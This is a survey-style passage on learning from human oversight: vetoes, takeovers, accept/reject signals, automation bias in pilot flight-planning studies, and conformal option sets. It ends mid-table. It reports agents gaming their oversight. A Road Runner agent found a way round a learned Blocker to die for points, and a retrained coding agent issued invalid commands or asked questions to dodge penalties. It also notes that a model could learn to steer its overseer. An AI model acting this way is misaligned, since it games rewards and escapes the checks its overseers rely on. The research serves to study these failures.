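Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single way to interpret vetoes, corrections, comparisons and many other kinds of feedback. They treat each one as a choice from a set of options, which the person may never have seen written down. The probability that the person chooses option *c* is

P(*c*) = exp(β *r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β *r*(*c*′))

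Here *r*(*c*) is the value to the person of the robot's behavior when they choose *c*, and the sum covers every option they had. β measures how reliably they choose well. When β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best option. With β = 1 and three options worth 3, 2 and 1, they choose them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

The agent can then work backwards from the answer to what the person values. Suppose moving the footage is worth 3 to the manager if the old links don't matter and −1 if they do. Clearing the cache is worth 2, doing nothing is worth 0, and β is 1. The agent starts out thinking that the links are as likely to matter as not:

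| Options on offer | Manager's answer | Agent's new belief that the links don't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Footage or nothing | Footage | 78% |
| Footage or nothing | Nothing | 6% |
| Footage or cache | Footage | 94% |
| Footage or cache | Cache | 22% |

When an overseer approves a single proposal, this shows only that they prefer it to the fallback, which is weak evidence that the proposal is good if the fallback is poor. Choosing it over a good alternative is much stronger evidence. A rejection is stronger evidence when the alternative is poor, because an action rejected in favour of doing nothing is probably bad, while one rejected in favour of a good alternative may still be acceptable.

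The agent also has to know which options the person was considering. In Jeon and colleagues' model, someone who switches a robot off would rather it stood still than did what it was about to do. But the researchers interpret punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person expected, citing evidence that people punish a robot for doing worse than expected. The manager might likewise refuse a decent plan because they expected a better one. In that case, the agent would be wrong to conclude that the manager would rather do nothing.

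A choice can also fail to show what the person cares about if the options don't differ on it. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug. If a person chooses between two routes that both end at the goal, their choice shows whether they mind the robot going over the rug, but not whether they care about the goal. A demonstration shows both, because the person could have led the robot somewhere else. In the office, every action on the menu frees at least 200 GB, so no choice between them can show whether the manager would have accepted 150 GB.

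Jeon and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask for whichever kind of feedback is likely to be most informative, taking the person's time into account. In their experiments, demonstrations worked best early on, when the robot had little information about what the person wanted, and comparisons worked best later.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a person's vetoes could keep a reinforcement learning agent from ever making a serious mistake, even early in training. A person watched the agent play a slowed-down Atari game and blocked every action that would have caused a catastrophe. The game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. After 4.5 hours of this, the researchers trained a neural network called the Blocker to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over at full speed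 for another 12 to 24 hours.

The researchers had to invent the catastrophes, because losing at Atari does no real harm. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. A person can prevent each of these at the last moment without being good at the game.

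The agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game without oversight. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed badly. Agents in this game can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another: it ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had probably seen nothing like this in training. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human overseer's 20,000 labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

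Agents that were penalised for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them caused far fewer, but never stopped completely. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot how bad a catastrophe was once it had stopped causing them. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%, so the Blocker has to stay on. The Blocker also worked on other Pong agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

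The human labour is the larger problem. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, the labelling time was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempts, or a little over four hours. It was this low only because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often, and it rises as an agent's behaviour improves. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, there were about 100,000 observations for each attempt, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous labelling. For Montezuma's Revenge, where agents took about 100 million frames to reach all the relevant rooms, the estimate was at least a year.

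### Letting a person take over

An overseer who takes control can show the system what to do as well as what to avoid. The simplest way to learn from people is *behavioural cloning*, in which a system copies recorded demonstrations. The system's small errors lead it into situations that nobody demonstrated, where it makes larger errors. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, collects the expert's actions in the situations the system reaches. But one version switches control between the expert and the system at random, which can make the steering feel delayed to a human driver.

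*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person decide when to take over and when to hand back control, and the system learns only from what the person does while in control. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The researchers warn that there was too little driving to draw firm conclusions.

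The researchers also used the timing of the takeovers to set a warning threshold. They trained several networks to drive, measured how much the networks disagreed whenever the person took over, and set the threshold at the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when disagreement at the start was above the threshold as when it was below.

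With HG-DAgger, someone has to watch the robot all the time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, instead had the robot ask for help when its situation was unfamiliar or it estimated a low chance of success. The user sets how often it may ask. In simulation, the robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder:

| Method | Who starts an intervention | Interventions per attempt | Human actions per attempt | Successes alone, out of 100 |
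|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Nobody | – | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.9 | 20 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.5 | 13 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.5 | 20 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.9 | 44 | 73 |

The intervention counts come from successful attempts during training. The cloned policy received extra demonstrations to make up for the interventions it lacked, so the interactive methods didn't do better simply because they had more data.

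ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often than HG-DAgger but needed more than twice as many actions from them. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden as the number of interventions times the sum of the switching time and the length of each intervention. By that measure, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if each switch takes the person as long as about 38 actions. But the measure leaves out the effort of constant watching, so it understates the burden of HG-DAgger, which requires it.

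Having to watch the robots mattered more when ten participants each supervised three of them in simulation. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, and participants made fewer interventions and slightly fewer actions with ThriftyDAgger. It also let them play a card-matching game while the robots worked, which HG-DAgger didn't. The results were closer on a physical robot that routed a cable around pegs, where ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10 of 15.

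### When a veto teaches more than a correction

Corrections are good training data only if the person does the task well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a crash, a system that copies them learns to brake late instead of avoiding the danger. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the decision to intervene as the main training signal. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The system still records what the person did after taking over, but reinforcement learning doesn't assume that those actions were right.

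They compared this with HG-DAgger in simulation, using artificial experts of varying skill. A score of 100 matches a good reference policy:

| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF | HG-DAgger | RLIF with randomly timed interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 90 | 88 | 73 | 43 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 29 | 28 |
| Walking on two legs | About 110 | 109 | 54 | 107 |
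| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 12 | 19 |

RLIF did far better than a poor expert, while HG-DAgger stayed close to the expert's level in the walking task. When the interventions came at random times, RLIF usually lost much of its advantage, so most of the information was in their timing.

The comparison probably overstates RLIF's advantage. Its artificial experts usually intervened when a separate estimate of each action's value showed that the agent was doing worse than the expert would. That estimate could reflect much more skill than the expert had, and RLIF's performance fell when Luo and colleagues made the estimate less accurate. With random interventions and the best walking expert, HG-DAgger scored 113, slightly more than RLIF. But RLIF also worked with a person supervising a real robot arm. It learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time after about 20 minutes, and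 to unfold a cloth 95% of the time.

The better kind of feedback depends on whether the overseer is better at judging actions or at performing them. The office manager knows which files matter but may not know how to compress a folder safely, so their vetoes may be more useful than their corrections. However, RLIF penalises every intervention. A robot arm mostly has to work better to avoid interventions, but a language model could learn to steer the overseer instead.

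### Robots since 2025

Recent robot systems still rely on people taking over, but combine the takeovers with reinforcement learning. *π∗₀.₆* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) trained a model that controls robots from camera images and instructions. The model learned from demonstrations, its own attempts and experts' corrections during those attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains came from the whole method, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed.

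Researchers disagree about how much to trust corrections. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) collects takeovers as HG-DAgger does and labels everything the person does as good. *ROVE* (2026) assumes that the quality of corrections varies, because a humanoid robot is hard to control remotely. *ReF-HIL* (2026) objects to treating corrections only as extra data, since this ignores the person's judgement that the robot needed to change its behaviour. *Q-OIL* (2026) finds that people don't merely react to the robot's latest mistake, although many methods assume they do.

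In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), the person sees a forecast of the robot's next several moves before deciding whether to take over, which is close to reviewing a short plan as a single proposal. If they take over, the system learns to prefer their action to its own, both in the current situation and in the ones it predicts would have followed. One takeover thus produces several training examples, though the person never saw most of those situations.

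In *UniIntervene++* (2026), another program decides when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control. A person can still take over in an emergency. The program keeps learning along with the robot, whereas the Blocker in the Atari experiments learned from a fixed set of human decisions.

### Coding assistants that learn from their users

Saunders and colleagues had to pay for every label with a researcher's time. Coding assistants get theirs from people who are already answering proposals as part of their work. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they train it on acceptances and rejections. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and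 no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model should make a suggestion only when the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Fewer suggestions also leave the user with fewer decisions, which constant blocking can't do.

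An edit teaches more than an acceptance. If a user rewrites an assistant's draft, developers can use the new version as an example to copy, as the preferred member of a pair, or as a measure of how much was wrong with the original. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compared these uses, with a language model playing the user. Thorough editors fixed everything they disliked, while partial editors fixed only some of it. The researchers then measured how much a thorough editor still had to change in the trained model's summaries:

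| Training method | After thorough edits | After partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Copy the edited version | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer the edited version to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Copying the edited versions hardly helped when the edits were partial, because a partly corrected summary is a poor example. The preference method needs only the edited version to be better than the draft, but after thorough edits it made the summaries worse than no training. Combining the two methods worked best for summaries, but for emails the preference method alone did about as well or better. Misra and colleagues have not yet tested whether real users edit in the same way.

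Other developers avoid asking users for feedback. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes training an assistant to suggest text that a person wrote, on the assumption that the person would have accepted it. This requires no extra work from the user but doesn't show what they would have refused. GitHub had this problem with its code suggestions. Examples of good edits couldn't explicitly teach the model what makes an edit bad, so the company added reinforcement learning with an automatic grader.

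*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) comes closest to learning from an offered set of actions. It trains a language-model agent to pick the better of two actions, one from an expert's record and one that a model generated. The method assumes the expert's action is better, without having a person compare the two, so the agent doesn't learn how a real overseer would choose.

### Actions that nobody judges

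In all these systems, the proposer influences which actions people judge. If Tab wrongly estimates that users would accept a certain kind of suggestion only 20% of the time, it will tend not to make such suggestions, so it will rarely get the answers that could correct the estimate. Tab's training relies on some randomness in its suggestions, which helps correct these errors. That is reasonable when a bad suggestion only distracts the user for a moment, but an office agent shouldn't randomly propose deleting backups to a manager who might say yes. It could instead ask the manager about such actions as hypothetical cases, with no way of carrying them out.

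A proposer can also learn to avoid judgement. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, retrained Cursor's coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours on users' responses. At first, they discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Without intervention, it would have made fewer and fewer edits. The developers fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

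Some recorded answers are also wrong. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding assistant that records a refusal if the user doesn't accept a suggestion within ten seconds, even if they are still reading it.

Careless approvals do more damage. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 proposals are harmful and the manager catches 14% of those, the rate assumed earlier for a careless overseer. The manager refuses 7 and approves 43, and training treats all 43 as acceptable. If the lapses are random, a learned blocker with a low threshold could still stop a harmful type of action, because the manager refuses it 14% of the time and almost never refuses harmless ones. But if the manager always misses the same kind of harm, perhaps because the agent always describes it reassuringly, the data contain no trace of the problem, and more answers from the same manager won't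 help.

Developers can check approvals against what happens afterwards. Cursor, for example, measures how often the agent's edits stay in the code, and this rose by 2.28% in a test of the retrained Composer. But Farquhar and colleagues found that reward hacking returned when they based approval on results, so this check may be safer for auditing the overseer than for training the agent. It also comes too late to prevent an action like deleting the only copy of a contract.

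## Experiments comparing one recommendation with several alternatives

A manager may keep missing the same kind of harm because of carelessness or because of how the agent presents its proposals. Aviation researchers tested how presentation affects pilots planning routes with a computer's help. They were studying *automation bias*, people's tendency to let a machine's output replace their own judgement. An overseer with this bias may accept wrong advice, as when the manager approves deleting the backups because the agent recommended it. They may also fail to look for what the advice leaves out, such as footage the agent never mentioned.

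### Three flight-planning tools

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots the common problem of choosing a new route when a storm lies across the planned one. Each pilot used one of three tools, with ten pilots per tool. All three showed weather maps and calculated the fuel and arrival time for up to four routes.

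- With the *sketching tool*, the pilot drew each route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer only filled in the figures.
- With the *request tool*, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- The *automatic tool* added a suggested route that appeared as soon as the computer detected a problem.

The automatic tool in effect proposed a single route, although the pilot was free to draw a different one. No tool showed several of the computer's routes side by side. The experiment therefore compares receiving a recommendation with having to come up with alternatives, which is close to, but not the same as, comparing one proposed route with a set of them.

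The pilots had flown commercially for 9,300 hours on average. They all worked through the same four cases in the same order and described their thinking aloud.

### When the suggestion was good

In the second case, a pilot could pass north or south of a line of thunderstorms. The southern storm looked smaller, but the plane would have a tailwind to the north and a headwind to the south. Four of the ten pilots with the sketching tool went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in this group had never opened the wind map. The computer suggested going north, and nine of the ten pilots with the request tool and all ten with the automatic tool went north.

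The suggestions also changed how closely pilots looked at the weather. In the first case, six of the ten pilots with the sketching tool worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one in ten in each of the other groups. Six of them also chose a route that stayed further from the storm. To draw a route leg by leg, they had to zoom in on the point where the plane could turn south, and they saw how close the storm was forecast to come. Some wondered aloud what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine.

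Both routes were reasonable in this case, so the lack of scrutiny did no harm. Layton and colleagues had not expected the difference. They acknowledge that as designers they had not thought enough about uncertainty in the weather, the same mistake the pilots using the automatic tool had made.

### When the suggestion was poor

The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered storms. Layton and colleagues chose it because the computer would recommend a poor route. The computer treated the forecast as certain, so when it searched for a route without turbulence or rain, it sent the plane east through a gap between two severe storms that might grow together. A western route was clearly better, and the computer would find it if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain.

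| Tool | Case 2: took the faster northern route | Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | Case 3: explored more than one direction in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Request | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Six of the ten pilots who received the poor suggestion rejected it, a catch rate of 60%. With so few pilots, the true rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots and one, and if the tools made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. There is stronger statistical evidence for the differences in the first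 two cases.

The last column of the table is more surprising because it shows that nearly all the pilots with the automatic tool worked out an alternative, so they weren't accepting the computer's route blindly. Several drew the western route and rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They had no third option in mind, so they went back to the computer's suggestion without considering that the storms on either side of it might move. In effect, they tested the alternative more strictly than the recommendation. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

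Some pilots who planned by hand also chose poor routes. One pilot with the sketching tool chose each leg separately and ended up with the same eastern route, never comparing the whole route with a western one. Another went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) reports on these 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. An early suggestion can influence how people assess the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives, and a poor one can strongly push them towards a poor decision. Holding the suggestion back until the overseer has formed a view may not fully prevent this. The pilots with the request tool saw no suggestion until they asked for one, and three of the ten still chose the poor route.

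### How often a suggestion can afford to be wrong

The second and third cases allow a rough estimate of when automatic suggestions are worth having. Compared with the sketching tool, a good suggestion prevented four pilots in ten from taking an inefficient route, and a poor suggestion led three more in ten to take a dangerous one. Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are poor, and suppose that taking the dangerous route is *D* times as costly as taking the inefficient one. Suggestions then do more good than harm if

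0.4(1 − *p*) > 0.3*pD*

If one suggestion in twenty is poor, this holds as long as *D* is below about 25. If one in a hundred is poor, the limit rises to 132. The inefficient route added 8 minutes and used some extra fuel, and flying into a severe thunderstorm could easily be more than 132 times as bad. There were too few pilots for these thresholds to be precise, but they show why suggestions that are nearly always right can still do more harm than good when the rare failures are severe. In the office, most suggestions save the manager a few minutes of looking through folders, but a single bad one could destroy the contracts.

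### What a second option could add

Layton and colleagues recommend that the computer find the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot compare them. They speculate that having to choose would make pilots look at the data and ask what happens if the forecast is wrong. They did not test this, and they warn that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that one of those offered is poor.

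A second route helps only if the overseer can tell a good route from a bad one, and it helps less when the two routes share flaws. Suppose each of the computer's routes has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, both routes are flawed only 1% of the time, so an overseer who can recognise a flaw does much better with two routes than with one. If half of the flaws in one route also affect the other, for example because both rely on the same forecast, both are flawed 5% of the time.

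The case for offering several alternatives is stronger when there is no single right answer. In the fourth case, a storm near Dallas was moving slowly northeast. Passing north of it saved about 3 minutes and 2% of the fuel, while passing south made the plane less likely to meet the storm. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route at a higher altitude. Layton and colleagues see no objective way to say which of them was right. A computer that recommends only the northern route hides this trade-off, and a cautious pilot who accepts it may never find out how little extra time and fuel the southern route would take.

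Comparing several routes takes extra time, though Layton and colleagues did not report how much. In the third case, two pilots with the sketching tool made six attempts to draw a route before settling on one. Offering them a set of routes would spare them most of that drawing, but they would still have to check the weather along each route.

### Consenting to an action

The flight-planning pilots could see the whole route they were judging. Approving an action is harder when the overseer has to work out what the system will do. Aviation researchers call a single proposal of this kind *management by consent*. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either the instruction set incompatible goals or the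 aircraft's automation followed it in an inappropriate way.

The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially when short of time, and so they didn't stop the proposed action. They did particularly badly when the problem lay in how the automation would follow the instruction, and were most likely to miss these conflicts when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, offers the explanation that pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments regularly. They check the ones that should change, to confirm that the system is working as expected. For example, when a pilot enters a different landing runway, some flight computers also delete all the altitude restrictions for the descent, because these may no longer be appropriate. The pilot doesn't expect this, so often doesn't check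 for it.

The overseer of an office agent can miss something in the same way. If the manager approves moving the footage to the archive server, they may check that it arrived, but they probably won't check whether the agent also emptied the recycle bin to speed up the move. The manager has judged the action they imagined, which is only part of what the agent will do.

Offering several alternatives would not solve this problem, since each could have its own side effects and the manager would have more descriptions to read. The manager needs a complete list of what each action will change, with anything unusual made hard to miss. Olson describes a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

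### Acting unless someone objects

Under *management by exception*, a proposed action goes ahead unless the overseer objects. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposal to let aircraft choose more of their own flight paths while air traffic controllers deal only with the exceptions. They describe a dilemma in which stepping in early may disrupt a flight that was never in danger, but waiting may leave the controller too little time to fix the problem.

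An overseer who is asked for consent knows there is something to judge, whereas under management by exception they first have to notice this themselves. Suppose the overseer recognises 60% of harmful actions when they look, but sees only half of the agent's notices before the deadline. They will stop 60% of the harmful actions if the agent has to wait for an answer, and 30% if it treats silence as permission.

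Olson's review suggests that failing to notice is the bigger problem. As automation took over direct control of aircraft, pilots made fewer wrong control actions but more often failed to act when they should have. Olson attributes this partly to people being poor at watching for rare events. Mistakes can also take effect long after they are made. A wrong navigation entry made before take-off may not change the plane's course until hours into the flight, so the best time to object passes while everything still looks normal.

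An overseer who notices a problem also has to understand it and be able to stop it. In 1994 the copilot of an Airbus landing at Nagoya, Japan, accidentally switched on a mode that directs the aircraft to climb away. The pilots kept trying to land but couldn't work out why the plane was resisting them. The autopilot's design at that time didn't let them override it by pushing on the controls. The plane stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

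As in the partially observable off-switch game, someone with the right to object may lack the information to use it well. In *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System*, Smith, Billings and colleagues (1999) contrast who has control with who has the data in air traffic management.

### Eighteen experiments together

Single experiments with ten people per group can't settle much, and their results often conflict. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Its researchers counted a system as more automated if it took on later stages of the work, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information, or did more within a stage. They then calculated how closely each outcome followed the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means that the outcome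 rose with every step up in automation:

| Outcome | Average association with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance on other tasks while the automation worked | +0.29 |
| Performance on the main task after the automation broke down | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload people reported | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better performance when the system worked and worse performance when it failed. The improvement on the main task is well established, but the decline after failures was only just statistically significant, and the reduction in workload narrowly missed significance. The decline was most likely to appear when automation extended from analysing information to selecting an action.

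For the office agent, this is the step from listing the large folders and their last-opened dates to recommending that the manager delete one. The finding suggests that a good summary of the facts may serve an overseer who needs to stay alert better than any form of recommendation. It doesn't show whether several recommendations are safer than one, because the analysis did not separate systems by the number of options they offered. The analysis also measured how well people took over a task after the automation had failed completely. That kind of failure is easy to notice, whereas the pilots in the third flight-planning case had a computer that seemed to be working normally.

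### How far pilots resemble the users of AI agents

The flight-planning pilots had several advantages over an office manager. They were experts, they could check the computer's route against weather maps, and they had no other tasks during the experiment. Talking aloud may also have made them more careful. Even so, four out of ten accepted a poor suggestion. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' flying experience and how well they did, although a study of 30 pilots could easily miss a moderate one.

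The pilots also saw only four cases, after about an hour and a half of training. They had no time to become complacent, as the user of a reliable agent might after months of good suggestions, but they also had no time to learn the computer's weaknesses. A pilot who had used the tool for a year might have known that it made no allowance for forecast errors, and might have stayed farther from storms.

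Proposing systems have changed more since these experiments than the people who oversee them. The flight-planning computer could not reason about uncertainty, and its mistake was obvious to anyone who thought about how storms move. A language model can assess whether a forecast might be wrong and explain its recommendation fluently. It should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the remaining ones will probably be harder to spot, and a persuasive explanation may make the overseer see less need to check for them.

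Some researchers doubt that experiments like these can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to criticism from Kaber, accept that the meta-analysis chose its 18 studies by reasonable criteria. But they argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges from the whole in ways nobody can deduce from experimental data. They would rather build knowledge inductively and draw design principles from it.

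## Experiments with option sets sized to the AI's uncertainty

The flight-planning computer recommended one route in every case, even when others were nearly as good. A system could instead offer one option when it is confident and more as its uncertainty grows. Since 2023, researchers have tested this with thousands of people, mostly on labelling pictures and once on fighting a simulated wildfire.

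### How past errors decide the size of a set

The usual method is *conformal prediction*. It starts with a system that gives each possible answer a confidence score, and uses the system's record on past cases to decide how low a score has to be before an answer can be left out. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version:

1. Collect past cases with known right answers, none of which the system saw in training.
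2. For each case, subtract the confidence the system gave the right answer from 1. The result is high when the right answer surprised the system.
3. Sort these surprise scores and choose a threshold that most of them don't exceed.
4. In a new case, offer every answer whose surprise score would be at or below the threshold.

Suppose the office agent has nine past requests on record, and the manager has said which action was right for each. The agent had given those actions confidences of

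92%, 85%, 80%, 71%, 64%, 50%, 41%, 22% and 5%

The manager wants sets that contain the right action 80% of the time. With *n* past cases and a target rate of 1 − α, the threshold is the surprise score in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up and counting from the smallest. Here that is position 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 1 − 0.22 = 0.78. The agent therefore offers every action in which it has at least 22% confidence. For a 90% target, the position is 9 and the cut-off drops to 5%:

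| Confidence in cache / footage / compression / backups | Offered at 80% | Offered at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 93% / 3% / 2% / 2% | Cache | Cache |
| 55% / 30% / 10% / 5% | Cache, footage | All four |
| 28% / 26% / 24% / 22% | All four | All four |

This works because a new case's surprise score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the nine old scores, and in eight of those places it doesn't exceed the threshold. The agent's confidence doesn't have to be accurate. If the agent tends to be confidently wrong, it will have given the right actions little confidence in the past, which lowers the confidence cut-off and enlarges the sets.

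But new cases must resemble old ones, or more exactly, the cases must be *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling their order would not change how probable they are. If the office takes on a new kind of client, the guarantee based on the nine old requests no longer holds.

The 80% is also only an average. With only nine cases, there is a 7% chance of getting a threshold whose sets contain the right action less than 60% of the time. Collecting hundreds of cases largely fixes this, but the sets can still be less reliable for some kinds of request than for others. If nine requests in ten are routine and the rest involve contracts, sets that contain the right action for 95% of routine requests and 45% of contract requests still reach 90% overall. Hullman and colleagues note that applied researchers sometimes mistake the guarantee for a "personalized" one that holds for each case.

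### Variable sets against lists of three

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial designed to separate the benefit of seeing several likely answers from the benefit of sets that vary in size. Each of the 450 participants did one of three tasks: naming an object after seeing its picture for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. They worked without help, with the AI's three most likely answers, or with a conformal set, whose size depends on the AI's uncertainty. They could always give an answer that wasn't in the list or set.

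The researchers matched the two kinds of help so that both contained the right answer about equally often. The table gives the improvements in accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual participants differed:

| Task | AI's first guess correct | Average set size | Gain from sets over no help | Gain from sets over lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
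| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six gains are statistically significant. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with lists of three. When the researchers repeated the task with a looser method, whose sets averaged 2.8 emotions, accuracy was 56.9%. People did about equally well with sets of a given size under both methods, but the looser one produced fewer single-answer sets, which people were most accurate with. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI narrowing the choice to one answer when it can. The trial can't show how much people also benefit from using a set's size to judge when to be careful.

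Sets didn't consistently save time. They made people clearly faster only in the name task, probably because reading the options takes effort too.

In the emotion and name tasks, sets made people more accurate, but their final answers were still right less often than the AI's first guesses.

### Strict and lenient sets

Participants in this trial chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as the researchers had told them it would contain the right one. In the emotion task, for example, both rates were 92%. But the 8% of sets they rejected weren't necessarily the ones that lacked the right answer.

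Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people do better when they can't reject the AI's set of options. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about 1,200 distorted photographs, each showing one of 16 kinds of animal, vehicle or object. With a *strict* set, people had to choose one of the options. With a *lenient* set, they could also click "Other" and give a different answer. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the AI was right 84.8% of the time.

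Strict sets led to higher accuracy at every competitive threshold. A simple calculation shows why freedom can hurt. If sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, the freedom to answer outside them can help only in the other 10%. Let *r* be the share of those cases that people rescue, and *l* the share of the good sets that they wrongly abandon when they would otherwise have chosen correctly. Freedom improves accuracy only if

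0.1*r* > 0.9*l*

so people have to rescue faulty sets at more than nine times the rate at which they abandon good ones. If they abandon 5% of good sets, they need to rescue over 45% of faulty ones.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also found that, under the lenient version, people more often answered wrongly when the set contained the right answer than answered correctly when it didn't. Some of those wrong answers were other members of the set, a mistake people can also make with strict sets. The overall difference in accuracy is therefore better evidence of the damage done by the "Other" button than these counts are.

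### The wildfire game

Labelling a photograph is a single decision with one right answer, but an agent's overseer more often faces a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested strict sets in a game of this kind, with 1,600 people playing ten rounds each.

A player sees a forest divided into a 10 by 10 grid, with some squares on fire. At each step, they put out one burning square, and then the fire spreads at random. Squares with more trees catch fire more easily, and a burning square goes out by itself after three steps. The aim is to keep as many squares as possible from catching fire.

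An AI trained on 150,000 simulated games rates every burning square. The system rescales the ratings so that the best square gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then offers the squares whose ratings are within a distance ε of the best. It greys out the rest, and the player can't choose them. If five squares have ratings of 1, 0.95, 0.89, 0.4 and 0, the player gets these choices:

| ε | Squares offered | Who decides |
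|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The AI |
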